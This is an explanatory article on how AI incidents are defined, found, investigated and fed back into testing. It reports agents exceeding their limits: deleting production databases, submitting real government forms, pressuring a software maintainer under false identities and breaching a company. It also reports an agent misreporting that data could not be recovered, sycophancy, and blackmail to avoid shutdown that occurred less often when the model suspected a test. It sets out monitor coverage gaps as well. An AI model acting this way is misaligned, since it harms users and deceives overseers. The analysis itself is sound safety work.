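# AI incidents: how they are found, reported and investigated, and how they change testing and governance

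## What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, could have caused it. Developers, regulators and independent researchers study these events, much as airlines and hospitals study theirs, because failures that nobody thought to test for before release can appear later. The practice is young. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy governments, still called "AI incidents" an emerging term, and two years later its scope is still not settled.

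In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped the code base of a firm that was trying it out, then gave a false account of what it had done. Replit's chief executive apologised. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell or other software, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the deletion among the harms that such systems have already caused, citing a Business Insider report. Few people would dispute that this was an incident, because the product was on the market and a customer lost something by using it. There is more disagreement about cases in which no harm occurs.

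### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually because something outside the system's control prevented it. Wei and Heim give the example of a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user but social media platforms remove before it spreads. A hazard comes earlier and is a condition rather than an event. For example, a model's ability to write attack software is a hazard even when nobody is using the model.

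The OECD draws its lines elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its definition after more than 18 months of expert deliberation, by the account in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident, for the OECD, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

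- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These categories are broad. Psychological harm falls under health, an organisation's financial loss falls under property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. But an event is an incident only if the harm has happened. An event that could plausibly have led to harm is an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses in that category.

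Wei and Heim count a near miss as an incident. They use "hazard" for the underlying condition and "situation" for the stage between the two, when the condition meets an environment where it could do damage, as when a company releases a model with a dangerous ability. People can find an incident through the harm it did or nearly did, but they have to search for a hazard through evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). Wei and Heim do not claim that their definition is ideal or ready to apply as it stands.

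A year later the field was no closer to agreement. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the definitions in use into two groups. Most policy definitions, including the OECD's, require that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harms and alleged harms. The first open problem the paper lists is whether to standardise these definitions. Participants in a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also discussed the need for consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

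An event from July 2026 shows how far the definitions diverge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in some runs they went beyond the exercise and acted against real projects and people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the maintainer refused and investigators found no resulting harm. The event is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, which includes near misses, but a hazard under the OECD's. One could argue that deceiving the maintainer was itself a harm, and if a harm that small counts, the OECD's label would change.

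American agencies have since added a definition that does not depend on harm. On 16 October 2026, three of them (NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate agents. The practices use the term "SI", for super intelligence, because a recent executive order tells agencies to use it in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The British agent's approach to the maintainer seems to qualify as a full control incident, regardless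 of the refusal. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that carried a foreseeable risk of a control incident, which places it one step further from harm than Wei and Heim's near miss.

The "uninstructed" requirement also excludes events that the other definitions include. If an outsider hijacks an agent by planting instructions in text that the agent reads (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. The same reasoning would exclude the $25.6 million scam that Wei and Heim cite, in which criminals used AI as a tool. The scam is an incident under both the OECD's definition and Wei and Heim's because it caused a financial loss.

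The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records two of these disagreements among participants at a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. The first is between "damage-centered" definitions, which require proven harm, and "concern-centered" ones, which include warning signs. The second is over whether misuse of a system that works as intended should count alongside malfunctions. Participants also found diffuse effects difficult to classify. For example, rapid job losses from automation may harm society, but they don't result from a single event.

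Some of this dispute is about labels, since the OECD records near misses under another name. Whether anybody collects them matters more. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI, though mature high-risk industries treat near-miss tracking as a normal part of detection. The strongest case for a narrow definition concerns legal duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that overly broad reporting mandates would bury the serious cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. The forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which would have to file the reports, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. However, it supports a narrow duty to report, which is compatible with a broad definition of an incident. The Future Society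 recommends roughly this combination, with a broad definition, mandatory reports for severe incidents, and voluntary channels for near misses.

### The parts of an agent system

Accounts of incidents use several technical terms. A harness is the software, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools wrapped around a model. It determines what the model can access, so a model without a browser in its harness cannot submit a form on a website. A safeguard is anything outside the model's training that blocks or limits harmful behaviour, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a network rule that keeps an agent off the open internet. A monitor is a system, often another model, that reads transcripts or actions and flags suspicious ones.

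A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's steps on one task. Investigators need the sequence because single steps can look harmless. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Opening a page, filling in fields and pressing "submit" were all part of the assignment. Only the address was wrong, so a monitor that checked one action at a time, without seeing the task, might have flagged nothing.

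### Four stages, and what each can prove

An AI incident can happen at any of four stages: training, while the developer is still changing the model; testing, when the developer or an outside evaluator runs it on tasks chosen to learn about it; internal use by the company's own staff; and use by customers after public release. Some writers use the word "incident" only for the last stage. Wei and Heim do not, because a model could harm an employee during training or testing. Perset and Aranda note that training on proprietary material may infringe copyright before anyone has used the finished system.

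The events of 2026 support the wider usage. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the breach presumably mattered no less to Hugging Face because it happened during a test. The stage at which an event happens is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it did, though a much better guide to what the event is evidence of. Whether the law requires a report is a separate question. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

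An incident during training shows that the training process can produce a particular behaviour. The model will change again before release, and the behaviour may disappear, or a careless fix may hide it. The National Law Review reports that the American practices advise developers to recover from training incidents without reinforcing the behaviour or making later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Testing shows what a model does under conditions the testers chose or, sometimes, created by accident. The visa applications began with a practice page that would not load. The test alone is not enough to establish whether a customer's agent would meet something similar. California's law takes account of test conditions in one of its categories, which covers a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, that category excludes behaviour in a test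 designed to elicit it.

Internal use is closer to ordinary use, because the agent does real work on real systems. But the users are unusual, since a developer's engineers may give an agent far wider access than a customer would. An incident among them can therefore accurately show how the model behaves but give a misleading idea of how often customers will have the same problem.

Incidents after public release, such as the Replit deletion, give the most direct evidence that a product fails in customers' hands with its safeguards in place. The deletion doesn't give a failure rate, though, because calculating one requires knowing how much people use the system. One deletion in a thousand sessions calls for a different response than one in ten million, and the news report of the deletion doesn't contain enough information to tell which is closer.

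### What a model can do and what it does

Interpreting an incident also requires distinguishing capability from propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone pushes it to do its best, and propensity is how often it does a given thing, unprompted, under stated conditions. A single success can establish a capability, but measuring propensity requires repeated runs and a count of how often the behavior occurs.

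In the British test, the institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent, comprising 19 actions. The definitions also leave open whether this counts as one incident, ten or nineteen. The 8 per cent figure is easy to misread. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to see the most that the agents could do, so Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading the result as a failure rate for commercial products.

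The figure contains some information about propensity, because in 10 runs the agents went after real projects without being told to. But those agents had a hacking task, an open connection and reduced safeguards. A customer is probably asking the product for something other than a hacking exercise, the safeguards are on, and the harness may not reach the open internet. Each of these differences could change the rate, and the test can't show by how much. To learn how often the behaviour occurs in the product, someone has to run the product as customers get it, on the kind of work they give it, and count the runs in which the behaviour appears.

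In Wei and Heim's terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, and a test that removes safeguards is a way of finding hazards. When the agent being tested reaches a real maintainer, the test has also produced an incident.

### The steps of handling an incident

The American practices sort the work into five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They build on older cybersecurity guidance, which Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in an abstract for the May workshop published by NIST (2026), summarises as four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Saul argues that each of these needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. The newer practices deal with the reverse case, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and they give reporting a phase of its own that runs alongside the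 others. Neither scheme has a separate phase for turning the incident into a lasting test, although the newer one does suggest replaying the incident's trajectory to check that the repaired controls would have caught it. With that step added, the sequence is:

1. Prepare: limit what the system can reach, decide who is in charge, and rehearse.
2. Detect the event, through monitors, staff, users or outsiders.
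3. Judge how severe it is and tell the people inside the company who have to act.
4. Contain it: stop the agent, pause similar ones, revoke any credentials it obtained, and keep the logs.
5. Report it to the authorities where the law requires, and tell the people affected.
6. Find out why it happened.
7. Build a test from it, and try the repaired system against that test before restarting.
8. Change how the company trains, releases or supervises its models where the cause lies there.

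## Why some failures appear only in use

Developers run thousands of tests on a model before release, but customers are still the first to encounter some failures. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of advanced models depend on context and may become apparent only after release. Some are known unknowns, such as how a model will behave in a sensitive setting, and others are unknown unknowns, such as uses that nobody foresaw. The documented cases show at least seven more specific mechanisms, and several cases involve more than one. The companies concerned wrote most of the accounts. They had the logs, but they also had reasons to prefer some explanations.

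### Rare failures

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. At 2 million sessions a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 600 failures a day, and the test can't distinguish that from zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 6 million sessions without a failure, which is three days of traffic.

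The bound also assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of what customers do, and they seldom are. Ten thousand maths problems answered without a failure don't limit how high the failure rate could be in conversations about grief. Testers can find more failures by picking cases that are likely to fail, but the failure rate in such a test no longer shows how often customers will meet the problem.

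Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong type of server in August and September 2025, after public release, and made the answers worse. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which resells Anthropic's models, the fault affected fewer than 4 requests in a million, so a test of 10,000 requests would have had at most a 4% chance of including an affected one. But sample size was only part of the difficulty, because the same fault at first affected 0.8% of all requests to the Sonnet 4 model, or about 80 in 10,000, and Anthropic's tests did not reveal it there either.

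### Long tasks

An agent that works for days takes thousands of steps, and it can fail at any of them. If each step independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 0.1% over 10 steps and 39% over 5,000. A developer who tests only 10-step runs would rarely see a failure, and could then release an agent that often fails on long jobs.

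In real runs, steps are not independent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two reasons, based on a model that the company paused during internal use. The model often kept trying after a restriction blocked it, where earlier models had stopped, and its recall of its instructions was worse on long runs. Both raise the failure rate as a run goes on. If the chance of failure per step doubled after the first 1,000 steps, for example, the 39% would become 59%. When there are several agents, one agent's steps can also depend on another's, because what one discovers can help the rest, as it could among the cooperating agents that broke into Hugging Face.

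Dependence can instead concentrate failures in a few runs. An agent that has misread its task, for example, may make ten bad moves in a row. If failures always came in bursts of ten, with the same average rate per step, only about 5% of the 5,000-step runs would contain any, though those runs would be much worse. A failure rate measured on short tasks can therefore lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate how often long tasks will fail, and the developer has to run long tasks to measure this.

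### User approval and a missing test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update changed how the model ordinarily behaved, so testers would not have needed a huge sample to see the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the checks before release.

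The cause lay in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the developer has a model write responses, scores them with a weighted mix of reward signals, and adjusts the model towards the responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

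Before the update's release, OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

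The A/B trial was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings even if its answers haven't improved, so sycophancy may have helped the update pass.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the quantitative results and shipped the update because the trial users had responded well. It has since described this decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to staff, who changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode was short, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about it, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

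OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had released this one without much notice because it expected the effect to be subtle.

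### Changes around the model

A model's behaviour also depends on its harness and on the servers that run it. A company can change either without retraining the model, so tests it runs only for new models may never cover the change.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, an update to the surrounding code restored a set of old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprovoked. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation. Staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another told it not to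 fear offending the "politically correct". In a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it. The same instruction would presumably lead to a polite answer to a polite question, so a test would have needed hostile threads to show the fault.

The old instructions may not have been the whole cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse, pointing out that Musk had wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Both accounts could be right. The ablations are evidence that those lines triggered the behaviour in this model, but a model with different training might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. Outsiders can't check this because xAI has published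 its prompts but very little about its training.

Two months earlier, on 14 May, somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and the bot started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review. It promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July instructions arrived through an update to upstream code, which a check on direct prompt edits might not cover.

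Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem describes three overlapping faults in its servers. A routing error sent short requests to machines set up for very long inputs. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (the fragments of text a model produces one at a time) that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third fault was a bug in the compiler that translates code for Google's TPU chips, and it could make the system drop the most probable token. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the root cause.

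Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually produce severe accidents. The compiler bug was not severe in that sense, but it shows how a sensible fix can expose a fault that an earlier one had hidden.

The routing error also grew by accident when engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic across servers. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. That figure understates how many people the error reached, since about 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

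Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may not detect it. The evaluations were also noisy. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and a prompt that failed once could work the next time. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms.

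Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to cut long waits. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much less delay, and it misjudged which of the two users cared about.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working while progressively losing its record of why it had made its earlier choices.
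- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. This hurt the quality of its code.

The second change passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that users had left and resumed, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) also notes that employees were using different builds from the public. Customers had evidence that staff lacked, and one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She reported that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely.

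### Long conversations with people in distress

A test that consists of one question and one answer cannot show what happens after two hundred messages. After several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT gives the number of a crisis line when a person first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

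In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave initial estimates of how many people this might affect. The categories overlap.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages: also implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
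| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in the spring, so 0.15% is 750,000 people a week, and the audience had presumably grown by October. This number measures exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could occur, but not how many people got a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about self-harm, but it did not give the original rate, so nobody outside the company can work out the number of failures.

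Even the exposure is hard to measure, a task OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. If, as OpenAI's figures suggest, 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a million messages contain 100 of them. A detector that is right 99% of the time would catch 99 of those and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

For that reason the company also tests on difficult cases that it selects because earlier models handled them badly. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 gave compliant responses 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, again using cases chosen because failure was likely. OpenAI warns in an addendum to the model's safety documentation that error rates on hard cases do not represent average traffic, so the remaining 9%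 does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is also some dispute about what counts as a failure.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, partly closing a gap it had admitted after the sycophancy update. But warning signs can also be spread over separate conversations, each harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one chat to a later one for a limited time. In the company's tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses increased by 50%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so this could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

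### Real permissions

Tests of coding agents normally run in a sandbox, a sealed copy of a computer system with nothing valuable in it. Deleting a database there does no harm, and the test may still count as a pass if the agent finishes the task. On a customer's system, the damage from the same command depends on what the agent can access.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted data from a production database, which serves the live application, during a 12-day coding experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, according to NDTV. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent working on a draft could access the live data. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. He suspected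 that the agent had either made this up or not known about the option. The application was a demonstration, but he put his loss at around 100 hours of work.

Replit's response dealt mainly with the agent's access and did not require the model to behave better. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its tools for undoing changes, and started building a planning mode that lets users discuss work with the agent without risking live code.

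A more destructive case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, founder Jeremy Crane says the agent deleted the production database and its backups with one command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but a model's account of its own past actions is weak evidence of why they happened. Crane put more blame on the systems around the agent, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. By his account, Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and asked for no confirmation before deleting both, and the agent's credentials gave it access to production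 from the test environment. As a harmed customer, Crane had an interest in blaming Railway, but if he described the set-up correctly, a careless employee with the same credentials could have done the same thing.

### Models that recognise a test

Under the other mechanisms, a model would behave the same way in a test as in use if the conditions were the same. This no longer holds if the model can recognise a test and acts differently when it does.

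Wei and Heim cite an experiment from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) as a demonstration of blackmail. Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where the models learned that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. In one version, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

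This result comes from one model from 2025 in one contrived scenario. The researchers did not assign the model's belief at random, and whatever led it to call some runs a test may also have made blackmail less likely in those runs. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how recognizing a test affects behavior. It still counts against the common objection that models misbehave in such experiments because they recognize that the scenario is fictional and play along. Here the model misbehaved far less when it said the scenario was a test.

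If recognition has even part of this effect, a developer cannot interpret a clean test result without knowing whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, because the model can recognise those too. The developer would have to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

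### Which of these could better testing have caught?

Sycophancy was probably the easiest failure to catch. OpenAI could easily have tested whether the new model agreed with mistaken users more often than the old one did, and some of its testers had sensed a problem even without such a test. The instruction to keep messages short was nearly as easy to catch. When Anthropic finally removed the system prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%, and the company withdrew it at once.

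xAI would probably have found the July fault in Grok if it had run the new code on a sample of real threads, including hateful ones, since the fault appeared in public within hours. A better test would not have prevented the May incident, in which somebody bypassed the review.

Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the code containing the bug that cleared old reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change was to blame, and a reviewer that flagged every change would also have passed. The result would be more informative with a count of false alarms.

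Developers can test long conversations once they know that length matters, and OpenAI now does. No test of the model before its release could have found the server faults of 2025, because the faults did not exist yet. Anthropic responded by running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

Keeping databases separate and backups out of the agent's reach is a better first step against the deletions than testing, because it limits the loss however often the agent issues a destructive command. A developer could measure how often that happens and train the rate down, but with enough customers, some customer will eventually lose data even at a very low rate.

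More testing of the usual kind helps least with the remaining cases, which are very rare failures and models that recognise tests. A gradual release can help with both, because the model is doing real work and fewer people are exposed. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a release to 1% of those 2 million daily sessions would produce about six failures a day instead of 600. Six a day is enough to learn from if somebody notices them.

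## How incidents are found

A developer can learn of an incident from an automated monitor, a user's complaint, its own staff, a search of old transcripts, or an outsider. In the documented cases, discovery took from a few hours to eleven months, and the longest delays occurred where nobody was keeping or reading the relevant records.

### Automated monitors

A monitor is usually the fastest way to find an incident, because it can interrupt an agent that no person is watching. OpenAI monitors customers' use of its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the monitor can pause or end a conversation when the agent may have misread its instructions while doing something consequential, such as moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. The user can then compare the monitor's findings with the original request and, in some cases, let the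 agent continue.

OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes the gaps in coverage. Coverage depends on which API, or interface, the customer's software uses to call the model. The monitor does not cover the Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply there. It covers the Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer uses certain features that let it detect when one request continues another. Otherwise, the customer can receive an alert while the agent continues running. The help page describes the coverage more narrowly, mentioning only Responses API requests that use those features.

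The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so it may stop the conversation only after a deletion has gone through. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

Monitoring can be less extensive for the agents that AI companies use internally. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the company's offline monitors cover. Offline monitors check records after the event, so they can find an incident but not stop it.

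| Internal traffic at Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent harnesses | Model's output | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Model's output | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls in common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

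According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic that had 0.2% coverage.

The table doesn't cover all internal use. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents, which also ran unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

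A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting switched off the logging of flags. About 50,000 people had access, and the company could not tell from the lack of flags whether any of them were misusing it. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to ai.rud.is, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of red-teaming, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

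### How many flags are real

Even a monitor that works well produces mostly false alarms when incidents are rare, as with the messages showing signs of psychosis. Suppose that 100 sessions in 1,000,000 contain an incident, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- Real incidents flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless sessions flagged: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

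Catching more incidents would barely change the share of flags that are real. If the monitor caught all 100 incidents, still only 2% of its flags would be real, whereas halving the rate of false flags would raise the share to 3.7%. A second check on the flagged sessions would help much more. If it kept 95% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 140 flags would remain, and 90 of them would be real. It would also miss five more incidents, bringing the total missed to ten. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two language models reading the same transcript may well be misled by the same passage.

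Anthropic's offline system has a second stage of this kind, which leaves about 50 trajectories a week for its researchers to read. At that pace, reviewing 5,095 flags would take them about two years, and reviewing 140 would take less than three weeks.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff dismissed some correct flags on training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say why staff dismissed the flags, but one plausible reason is that reviewers who see mostly false alarms come to expect them.

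Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour from internal testing and real use. Some of the tests deliberately tried to provoke such behaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company's review was slower than he would have liked.

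Developers can review fewer sessions by sampling them, but sampling is better for measuring common behaviours than for finding rare ones. A 0.2% sample of a million sessions contains 2,000. A behaviour that occurred in 1% of sessions would appear in about 20 of these, which is enough to roughly estimate its rate. But if only 100 of the million sessions contained an incident, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%. Sampling 0.2% of individual requests instead works better for long runs, because a run of 1,000 requests has an 86% chance of having at least one sampled. However, that request may look harmless without the rest of the trajectory.

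### What users notice

Users are good at finding failures that they can see and dislike. Customers of Replit and PocketOS could see without a monitor that their data was gone. Gradual or intermittent faults take longer to find. When server faults affected Claude in August 2025, developers were widely sharing examples by the end of the month. Their complaints were good evidence that something was wrong but did little to identify the cause, and some developers suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks did not catch the problems right away and that the team identified them only after numerous user reports.

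Many users never complain to the company, but their annoyance may show in the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses that annoyance to find failures. Reasoning models, which the company calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations and look for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. OpenAI does not tell the judges in advance which failures to look for. For each conversation they find, a judge assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, quotes the evidence, and scores the severity from 0 to 7. The judges then group similar cases to find patterns.

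Conversations in which the mood soured were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted rows without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. Users seemed not to notice some of the failures.

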